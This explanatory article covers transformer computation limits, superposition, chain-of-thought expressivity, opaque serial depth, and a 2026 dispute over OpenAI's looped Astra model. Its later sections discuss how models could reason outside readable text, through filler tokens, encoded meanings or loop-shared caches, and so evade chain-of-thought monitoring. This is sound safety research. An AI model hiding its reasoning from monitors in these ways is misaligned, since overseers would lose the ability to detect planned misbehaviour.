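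Researchers have found induction heads inside language models and, for many tasks, a compact representation of the task itself. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes how researchers extract this representation. They use causal tests to identify the attention heads that most affect performance on prompts with examples, then condense the task information into one vector, called a function vector. When they add it to the activations on a prompt with no examples, the model can still perform the task. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) reports that such vectors appear in tasks including translation and factual recall.

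Gatmiry and colleagues cite a finding by Min and colleagues that language models can infer a task even from examples with random labels. Gradient descent would fit those labels and learn the wrong mapping. This suggests that the examples often help the model select which of its existing abilities to use. For instance, three pairs of English and French words are too few to teach a model the vocabulary, but they can show that the task is translation.

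A function vector is the result of reading the examples, and some gradient-like process could still produce it. We can't use convergence speed to test this on translation, because translation has no known condition number. A fairer test would give pretrained models numerical regression problems in text, vary the condition number κ between prompts, and check whether the activations contain the transformed inputs that GD++ would produce.

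## How many features a layer can compute at once

Most of the limits so far concern how many steps a network can take in sequence, but there is also a limit on how much a single layer can compute in parallel. Language models seem to represent far more properties of a text than they have neurons, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated properties. Under the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents each property as its own direction in activation space, and these directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored this hypothesis in small trained networks.

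### Storing features

Researchers call a property of the input, such as the text being in French, a feature. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, so its output is a vector of 1,000 numbers. Suppose also that each feature has a direction, and that the output is the sum of the directions of all active features. A later layer can check for a feature by taking the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction.

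In a layer of 1,000 neurons, only 1,000 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but about six million can have pairwise dot products between −1/4 and 1/4. The number of these nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. If at most two features are active at a time, an active feature's readout is above 0.75 and an inactive one's is below 0.5, so a threshold can separate them without error.

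This works only if few features are active at once. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that k active features in n dimensions produce interference of about $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 100 active features and 1,000 neurons, the interference is about 0.32, which would cause frequent errors.

A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two neurons and two features, where the features' directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't overlap because their directions are still perpendicular to each other.

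### Counting what a layer can compute

If a layer stores "in French" and "is a question", computing "is a question in French" still takes a nonlinear step. The obvious method gives each new feature its own neuron, which outputs $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the values of the two stored features, each 0 or 1.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) asked how far neurons can share this work. In their main task, a network must compute a list of m′ ANDs, each of two input features. The network's weights determine which ANDs are on the list and in what order.

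Their lower bound comes from counting. Take any m′ pairs of inputs. There are m′! ways to order them, and each order is a different function. The same weights always compute the same function, so the network needs at least m′! different settings. If it has L layers of n × n weights with p bits each, it has $2^{Lpn^2}$ settings, and therefore

$$L\,p\,n^2 \;\ge\; \log_2(m'!) \;\approx\; m' \log_2 \frac{m'}{e}.$$

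With L and p fixed, the network needs at least on the order of m′ log m′ weights and $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons, so n neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. The argument does not depend on any unproven conjecture and holds for any activation function.

For one layer of 16-bit weights, the limits are as follows. The storage column assumes at most two active features.

| Neurons | Features the layer can store | Most ANDs it can compute in any chosen order |
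|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | At least 6 million | 870,000 |
| 2,000 | At least 37 trillion | 3.2 million |

Allowing errors changes the limit little. Suppose the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of m′ test inputs, each of which activates one of the chosen pairs. Two orders that differ on only a few inputs can then share weights, but Adler and Shavit show that at least $((1-2\varepsilon)m')!$ orders still need different weights. With 10% errors, the limit for 1,000 neurons rises from 870,000 to about 1.1 million.

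### Constructions that share neurons

Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to their bound. When each input appears in only a few ANDs, the network assigns every AND a random set of neurons and sends both of its inputs to them. Each of these neurons receives the number of active inputs, which is 0, 1 or 2. Subtracting 1 and setting negative values to zero leaves a positive value only if both inputs are active. The sets overlap, which adds noise, so the network averages over each set and then applies a threshold to remove the noise that remains. Inputs that appear in many ANDs need a different arrangement.

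The network makes no errors when at most two inputs are active, and it needs

$$n = C\sqrt{m'}\,\log_2 m'$$

neurons for some constant C. If C were 1, then 1,000 neurons could compute about 6,300 ANDs, far below the limit of 870,000. If C is more than about 3.2, they cannot compute even 1,000, and one neuron per AND would do better. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the width by a further factor of about $v\,2^v \log m$, where m is the number of inputs. For ten active inputs, $v\,2^v$ alone is 10,240. The construction shows that the bound is nearly tight for very large networks, but not that a layer of ordinary size can get close to it.

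*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that computes the AND of every pair of m inputs. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and activates when at least two of them are active. The average activation of the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair approximates the AND of that pair. Other active inputs sometimes activate these neurons too, but the error is small if few inputs are active.

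If the inputs are in superposition, computing an output for every pair of m inputs takes about $\sqrt{m}$ neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. There are about m²/2 pairs, so the number of outputs grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of neurons. This does not violate Adler and Shavit's limit of $n^2/\log n$ outputs for n neurons, because "all pairs in a standard order" is a single function, and the weights do not have to encode any choice. The ignored logarithmic factors can be large. Even when each input has its own separate entry, the proof requires a number of neurons proportional to $(\log_2 m)^8$, which, as Shi and colleagues point out, is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

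### What the bound excludes

The counting argument rules out a layer that computes exponentially many features, even though nearly perpendicular directions are that plentiful. It applies to networks of fixed depth and precision whose weights must be able to specify any list of features. For example, no layer with 1,000 neurons and a million 16-bit weights can compute a billion ANDs in whatever order we choose.

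The argument does not limit any single trained network, which computes one function. If that function has a short description, as the all-pairs function does, a few weights may specify a huge number of outputs. The order of the outputs also matters less in practice than in the proof. When only the set of ANDs matters, Adler and Shavit's bound for error-free networks falls to about $m' \log_2 \frac{m(m-1)}{2m'}$ bits, which shrinks to zero as the set approaches all possible pairs.

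The number of functions a layer can compute per neuron also depends on which neurons are counted. Li and colleagues calculated how long a vector must be for separate threshold units to read every pairwise AND from it. With a million features, ten of them active, their formula gives about 1,400 dimensions for all half a trillion ANDs to be correct with high probability. The formula is only approximate for so few active features. More importantly, each AND has its own readout unit, so although the vector is short, the network has half a trillion neurons after it to compute the ANDs.

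### Why dictionary size is not a count

Interpretability researchers often estimate features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Adler and Shavit cite a count of about 12 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. The researchers who made that count thought it was probably too low by orders of magnitude.

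The bound is compatible with 12 million ANDs. Specifying an arbitrary ordered list of that many takes about 265 million bits, which would fit in one matrix of 16-bit weights for about 4,070 neurons. A list 100 times as long would take about 2.2 billion such weights.

These numbers measure different things. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training, and the autoencoder may split one of the network's features among several entries. Activations in the middle of a model also contain features from every earlier layer, so the layer being studied may have computed only a few of them. Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, even though their directions barely moved from their random starting values. Transcoders come closer to counting computed features because they imitate a sublayer's computation, not just its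 activations, but researchers choose their size as well.

A feature can be read accurately from a layer and still may play no part in the network's behavior. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of inputs readable. For a given pair, the readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights on the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. If both inputs are active, weights of the same sign push a neuron further from zero, so those neurons have larger outputs on average. Nobody trained this layer to compute ANDs, and no later layer uses them. To count computed features, researchers would therefore have to test whether the network uses them, with interventions such as activation patching.

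### The dispute over compressed computation

A construction does not show that training will produce a similar network, and the result of the best-known attempt to observe computation in superposition turned out to have another explanation. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply the function max(0, x) separately to each of 100 inputs, most of which were zero at any one time. A network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average loss of 0.0833 per active feature. Theirs had a lower loss, apparently because it computed more functions than it had neurons.

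Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which they first presented at a workshop in 2025, traced this advantage to the setup. The network represented its inputs as random directions that were not quite perpendicular, and a residual connection copied this slightly mixed version of the inputs to the output. The network therefore had to correct the mixing as well, which is equivalent to learning

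$$y = \max(0, x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix M describes the mixing. Without M, the network did no better than one that ignores half the inputs. A network that had learned with M lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it. These are single runs, and Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain how the network exploits M, but the result removes the original reason for thinking that it computed in superposition.

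*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) then removed the residual connection and changed the loss from the square of the error to the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily. For instance, one error of 1 and one of 0 add up to 1 under either loss, while two errors of 0.7 add up to 0.98 with squares but 0.48 with fourth powers. The network now handled all 100 inputs about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half of them.

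Each input activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 sets. To check that these sets identify the inputs, the researchers moved the activations from one input's neurons to another's. In every pair they tested, the second input's output was then the strongest. A reconstruction that kept the sets but described all the weights with three numbers had a loss only 13% higher than the trained network's.

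This is good evidence that a small network can learn to compute in superposition. But the same network trained on squared error ignored half the inputs, so the outcome depends on the loss. Language models are trained on neither loss, so it is hard to say which result applies better to them.

### Learned circuits for ANDs

Trained networks can also share neurons differently from the constructions. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute all 4,950 ANDs of 100 inputs, usually with 1,000 neurons and three active inputs. Every neuron in these networks read every input with one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, whereas each neuron in the construction by Hänni and colleagues reads only a small share of the inputs.

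For any pair of inputs, the neurons then fall into four groups. Both weights are positive in group A and both are negative in group C, while groups B₁ and B₂ have one of each. Suppose each neuron also has a bias of 0.05 and no other input is active. If neither input of the pair is active, all four groups output 0.05. If one is active, group A and one of the B groups output 0.15 and the others output zero. If both are active, group A outputs 0.25 and the others output zero. The combination

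$$4\,(A + C - B_1 - B_2)$$

is therefore 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the many neurons in each group reduces the noise from other inputs.

This readout adds neurons whose weights have the same sign and subtracts the rest, as in the theorem about random layers. An interpretability researcher who expected the sparse construction would have looked for small sets of neurons that do not exist in these networks. The networks kept spreading the computation over all neurons even when they had enough for each AND to have its own.

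Adler and Shavit's construction was a better guide to what trained networks do. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025), small networks that learned Boolean formulas by gradient descent routed the inputs of an AND to a shared set of neurons, as the construction does.

### Indirect evidence from language models

For large language models, the evidence is much less direct. When a network computes in superposition, each layer adds interference, which could build up unless later layers remove it. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with layers that correct errors. If language models also correct errors, tests should show that they suppress small random changes to their activations but preserve changes along the directions of real features.

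Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tried this on six models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They changed the activations in an early layer and measured the effect near the end of the model. Their candidate features were differences between average activations on paired prompts, such as sentences about "he" and "she". They compared changes along one such direction with changes along a mixture of two, and summarized the results with an exponent. An exponent of 2 means only the size of a change matters, apart from differences in how sensitive the model is to each direction. A higher exponent means the model responds more to changes along one feature direction than to mixtures.

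The exponent was about 2.3 for the candidate features and about 2 for random directions. For directions from a sparse autoencoder, which the researchers tested in one model, it was also above 2, but by less. The difference between 2.3 and 2 is small in practice. At 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5% larger than a pure direction to have the same effect.

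Error correction would also help a model that only stores features in superposition, so this result does not show that the model computes new features in superposition. Stronger evidence would be a feed-forward block that computes more new features than it has neurons, together with interventions showing that later layers use those features.

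## Whether long reasoning must appear in the chain of thought

A transformer can compute many features in parallel, but its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence. To do more, it has to write text and read it back. Reasoning models do this at length before they answer, and developers check this chain of thought for signs of planned misbehavior. The check is far more reliable if long reasoning has to appear in the text than if it only usually does.

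### The argument from information flow

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that it has to. If $h_i^l$ is the activation vector at position i after layer l, a standard transformer computes

$$h_i^l = F_l\big(h_1^{l-1}, \dots, h_i^{l-1}\big).$$

Each step moves up one layer and can also move to a later position. After the last layer, the model can return to the first only by writing a token, which it then takes as input at the next position. Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, has a vocabulary of 262,144 (2¹⁸) tokens, so each token carries at most 18 bits back to the first layer.

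The model also keeps keys and values from earlier positions in the KV cache. But layer 5 at a new position can read only what layer 4 produced at earlier positions, so the cache does not allow a longer path.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that by default humans can understand it. The first claim follows from the architecture if "difficult" means needing more sequential steps than one forward pass provides. The second depends on training, because models learn to write from human text and so tend to use words as people do. They acknowledge that a model could give its tokens other meanings, that harmless-looking text may leave out the reasoning that matters, and that some harmful actions need little reasoning.

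### What written steps add

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) measured the benefit of written steps by comparing transformers with Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer. If CoT(t) is the set of problems that transformers can solve with t written steps, then

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \;\subseteq\; \mathrm{CoT}(t) \;\subseteq\; \mathrm{SPACE}(t + \log n).$$

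A transformer can do anything a Turing machine can do in t steps by writing about t tokens, and anything a transformer can do with t tokens on an input of length n needs only about t + log n memory. A transformer can therefore compose shuffles of five objects by writing a number of tokens proportional to n, but it cannot do this in a single pass at every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

A logarithmic number of steps adds very little computational power. With n = 1,000 and a chain of 20 binary tokens, there are only about a million possible chains. A circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. Each check takes one forward pass, so the depth stays constant. A chain of n binary tokens has 2ⁿ possibilities, which is too many to check this way.

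To simulate a Turing machine, the transformer writes one token per machine step, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction in which the machine moves along its tape. It then has to find out what the tape holds at the new place, which means finding the last time the machine was there. An attention head can average the moves so far, but this gives the place divided by the number of steps. Place 3 appears as 3/6 after six steps and as 3/12 after twelve. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a layer-norm hash, which scales the vector (x, y, −x, −y) to length one:

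$$\phi\big(\tfrac{3}{6}, \tfrac{1}{6}\big) = \phi\big(\tfrac{3}{12}, \tfrac{1}{12}\big) = \frac{(3,\, 1,\, -3,\, -1)}{\sqrt{20}}$$

Two such vectors have a dot product of 1 only if the places are the same, so an attention head can find the earlier visit. The construction needs idealized attention and an unusual form of layer normalization that can act on selected parts of a vector.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* for transformers whose numbers have a constant number of bits. With T written steps, such a transformer can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can. It can write down the value of one gate at each step, looking up only the two earlier values that the gate needs. When they trained models to compose permutations, square a number repeatedly and evaluate circuits, shallow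 models succeeded with a chain of thought, while models without one needed many more layers or failed.

### How much accuracy depends on the text

A transformer that cannot compute a function on every input may still answer correctly on almost all of them. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any constant-depth threshold circuit of polynomial size can reach. If someone replaces a model's chain of thought with text that does not depend on the chain's content, such as dots or a copy of the question, the model answers after a constant number of passes. Its accuracy then cannot exceed the ceiling, however it was trained.

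For random sequences of even permutations of five objects, the ceiling on long inputs is no better than guessing, or 1 in 60, assuming that TC0 differs from NC1. Part of the reason is that a circuit can disguise any sequence as a random one by inserting random permutations that cancel:

$$g_1\, g_2\, g_3 \;\to\; (g_1 r_1)\,(r_1^{-1} g_2 r_2)\,(r_2^{-1} g_3 r_3)$$

Removing $r_3$ from the product gives the original answer. So if a circuit were right on 99% of random sequences, we could use it to solve any sequence by disguising the sequence many times, running the circuit on each version, and taking the most common recovered answer. Ruling out even a small advantage over guessing takes a stronger proof.

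He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to use a chain of thought on sequences of 8 to 128 elements. The models solved every length, but their accuracy fell to guessing when the researchers erased the chain. This happened for every group they tried, including groups that need less serial computation, where the accuracy ceiling without a chain is above guessing. For those groups, the theorem does not account for the whole drop. The models always had a chain in training, so they probably never learned to work without it.

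The same caution applies to their results on competition mathematics, where nobody knows the ceiling. Erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. When the researchers kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. These results fit another theorem in the paper, that a finished chain must hold the answer in a form that a single pass can extract, though humans need not be able to read it.

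### Contentless tokens

Dots can help a model even when they replace written reasoning. If m dots follow a question, the model can process them in the same pass as the question, because they do not depend on any earlier computation. The dots give the model m more positions to work in, but a path from question to answer still crosses each layer only once. When the model writes out its reasoning instead, it must finish each token before it can start the next.

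Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, point out that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens stays inside TC0, because the equivalent circuit becomes wider but no deeper. They tested dots as filler on 3SUM, which asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero when each digit position is summed separately and only the last digit of each sum counts. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do. Each dot can add up one pair of items, of which there are 66 in a list of 12. The next layer can check whether a third item cancels the sum, and the final position can check whether any dot found a match.

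A four-layer model with 34 million parameters solved 3SUM perfectly with filler dots but did poorly without them, even after five times as many training steps. No theorem explains this failure, because the relevant size bound excludes even a 10-million-parameter model only once the list has about 10,000 items. The models learned to use the dots only when their training also included written chains that split the task into independent sums. Training on chains in which later steps depended on earlier results did not work, as one would expect if dots allow only parallel work.

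Language models from 2023 gained nothing from filler, but some later models do benefit from it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) report that filler raised accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2, two large open models. On some other tasks, the gain was only a few percentage points.

To see what happened at the dots, the researchers converted activations in every layer into scores for output tokens. With 25 dots, the intermediate results appeared across the dots, in the same order of layers as without dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each result appeared just before the model wrote it. Copying the cached keys and values at the dots from one problem to another changed the second problem's answer 35% of the time, but produced the first problem's answer only 6% of the time. The model evidently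 uses the dots, and the computation looks like one ordinary pass spread over more positions.

Dots nearly doubled accuracy on equations that the model has to solve in order. The reason is unclear, since dots don't reduce the depth these equations need. The extra positions may give the model more chances to complete each step in time for the next.

Dots carry no information only if the model could not have produced anything else. If it can output either of two tokens, or stop at different points, its output can carry information into the next forward pass, even if the text means nothing to a reader.

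### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated how much sequential work a model can do between readable points. They treat a whole response as one large circuit and mark some of its nodes as readable. In an ordinary language model these are the input and output tokens. The opaque serial depth is then

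$$\max_{u}\; \min_{C}\; \max_{P}\; \mathrm{length}(P).$$

Here u is a readable node, C is any circuit that computes u from earlier readable nodes, and P is a path through C. The size of C can grow at most polynomially with the number of parameters, because otherwise a large lookup table could replace almost any computation.

Adding, multiplying or comparing two numbers counts as one operation, and so does applying a function such as max(0, x) to one number. Adding k numbers takes ⌈log₂ k⌉ operations in sequence, because a circuit can add them in pairs. The example here is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output.

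| Part | Multiply | Add | Apply max(0, x) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The sum, 9, is an upper bound because another circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtained the following bounds for each Gemma 3 model at its maximum input length.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth |
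|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

Each layer contributes between 170 and 190 operations. The length of the text has little effect on the bound. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T for T tokens, so doubling the length adds only 8.

Other architectures behave very differently. The next table gives growth rates, up to a constant factor, for L layers, T tokens and vectors of D numbers.

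| Architecture | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|
| Transformer | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Continuous latent reasoning for R steps | R L (log T + log D) |
| Lasting memory that stores activations | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. If Gemma 3 1B did this for 1,000 steps, the bound would rise to about 4.5 million. This assumes the vectors it passes back are unreadable, which the authors consider uncertain.

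The rate for recurrent networks is also only an upper bound. State-space models have much shallower equivalent circuits because their linear updates can run in parallel. Only a nonlinear recurrent network might need all T steps.

### A second measure and a different number

Later in 2026, the AI safety organization Redwood Research proposed a variant called NLS depth, which has a stricter rule for what counts as readable. The tokens must have gotten their original meaning from training on human-understandable data, and developers must not add new kinds of output or adapt the model to use the tokens as a code for other data. Text still counts as readable if ordinary training later makes it hard to follow, so a company can calculate NLS depth before training a model.

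For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and inputs of S tokens, NLS depth is roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big).$$

Gemma 3 1B has L = 26, d = 1,152 and S = 32,768, which gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A detailed count gives 73 operations for each of the 22 layers that attend only to the last 512 tokens, 79 for each of the four that attend to the whole input, and 32 for the output:

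$$22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1{,}954$$

This is less than half the earlier figure of 4,490 for the same model. One reason is that Redwood Research allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values. The weights w₁ and w₂ are constants, so max(0, a₁w₁ + a₂w₂) depends only on the activations a₁ and a₂, and computing it takes one operation under Redwood's measure and three under the earlier measure. Gemma's activations have 16 bits, so two of them fit into one 32-bit value, which saves a round in many sums.

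A larger part of the gap comes from layer normalization, which accounts for 82 of the 169 operations that Brown-Cohen and colleagues count in a typical layer. Redwood Research calculates most of the scaling factors in parallel with other work and applies them later. This rearrangement would also lower Brown-Cohen and colleagues' count, so the figures differ partly because Redwood Research looked harder for a shallow circuit. To make figures comparable, Redwood Research recommends that companies report a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated the same way.

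### What the depth bounds leave open

Proving that a model must write out its reasoning on some task requires showing that every reasonably sized circuit for the task is deeper than the model. Complexity theory has very few lower bounds of that kind, and the upper bounds on models allow a lot of computation without written reasoning.

The depth bounds are generous even for composing shuffles of five objects, the standard example of a task that needs written steps. Each shuffle can be a 5-by-5 table of 0s and 1s, and combining two tables takes one round of multiplication and three of addition. Gemma 3 1B reads at most 32,768 tokens, so a circuit that combines shuffles in pairs needs 15 stages, or 60 operations in sequence. The bound of 4,490 allows about 75 times as many. Depth therefore doesn't make written steps necessary for this task at any length the model can read.

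Trained models use only a small part of this allowance. In the star-graph experiments, for instance, they learned to follow only three to seven links in one pass. Today's models therefore write out long reasoning mainly because they have not learned to do more of it internally, and better training could change that without a new architecture.

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute reached a similar view after consulting experts on circuit complexity. They told him that a depth bound is of little use unless it is very low, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026).

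NLS depth also includes operations that cannot hold any reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a repeated normalization adds 12,200 operations to the depth, although each run handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Redwood Research considers this a flaw in the definition. The measure is more informative about large changes, such as a thousandfold increase from latent reasoning.

Neither measure shows that the written steps accurately describe the model's reasoning. Both assume that tokens are readable, and if a model can do a task in one pass, it may not use the text to find the answer. Even when a model needs its text, a reader may see intermediate results without learning how the model got them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "The answer is 8" and then changes it to 7 without explaining why.

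Researchers can get some evidence of whether a model relies on information hidden in the wording of its chain of thought by paraphrasing the chain and checking whether the model still performs as well. If it does, it probably did not rely on such information. A drop in performance is harder to interpret. Redwood Research notes that paraphrasing can do moderate damage just by removing words that express doubt.

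### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model as a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before writing each token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, uses Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs 22 layers twice, as an example. It has the depth of a 44-layer model but stores the weights of only 22 layers. Running a whole model k times per token multiplies its opaque serial depth by about k.

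Critics feared that OpenAI was giving up readable reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation graph was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Korbak and Balesni, the 2025 paper's first authors, soon made similar statements. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses loops, but OpenAI has not confirmed it, and Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4. There is no obvious reason why 32 layers run twice should be harder to monitor than 64 layers run once, since the depth is the same.

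GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later OpenAI models may have been shallower. Redwood Research therefore considers it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as the models just before it. Even doubling the depth may matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of tasks models could do without written reasoning. At that rate, twice the depth would allow tasks about six times as long. But the experiments were confounded in several ways, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

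Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that OpenAI might have chosen a low loop count that it could easily raise. The evidence from published models is mixed. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter research model, used an average of 32 loops in training and can run with 64. Larger looped models have used far fewer, and Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop added too little to justify the extra computation. Some models also become unreliable when they run more loops than they did in training.

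Others worried more about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*).

A more technical objection is that the number of loops per token may not limit the depth at all. Each loop produces its own keys and values, and storing all of them takes a lot of memory. Suppose a model runs ten loops but can store only five sets of keys and values, so loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. At the next token, loop 1 reads what loop 6 computed at the previous token. Information has then moved from a later stage of the computation to an earlier one without passing through the text, which the argument from information flow rules out for standard transformers.

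In this design, every token can extend the hidden path by five loops. Over 1,000 tokens, the path could reach about 5,000 loops, although no token gets more than ten. The written tokens could be arbitrary filler. But the path stays short if each loop reads only what the same loop stored earlier, as in Nanbeige. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the cache between loops, which halved the memory but made the model worse.

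LatentMathBench, the arithmetic test on which Astra handled about seven times as many steps as GPT-4, was meant to look for signs of such a path. Each question lists random updates to a few variables, such as b = b − d, and the model has to give one final value without any reasoning tokens. On the original test, Astra handled about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model.

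The test's author says that this result alone proves nothing about the architecture. The original questions also mixed sequential with parallel work. Astra kept a smaller lead on two later versions meant to defeat statistical tricks. One uses only swaps, and the other uses only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation.

Even the new versions do not establish that Astra uses a long hidden path. A sequence of swaps is a composition of permutations, so a model without loops could do well if it had learned the associative scan, which combines the swaps in parallel rather than one at a time. Activation patching could distinguish the two mechanisms, but only OpenAI has access to Astra's activations.

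OpenAI's own evaluations found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Redwood Research thinks greater depth may help explain this, while Raschka attributes it mainly to shorter text.

Kahn reports that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture, but OpenAI does not appear to have published them by early December 2026. To settle the dispute, OpenAI would have to disclose the loop count, whether early loops can read what later loops stored at previous tokens, and whether its figure for depth covers a single token or a whole response.
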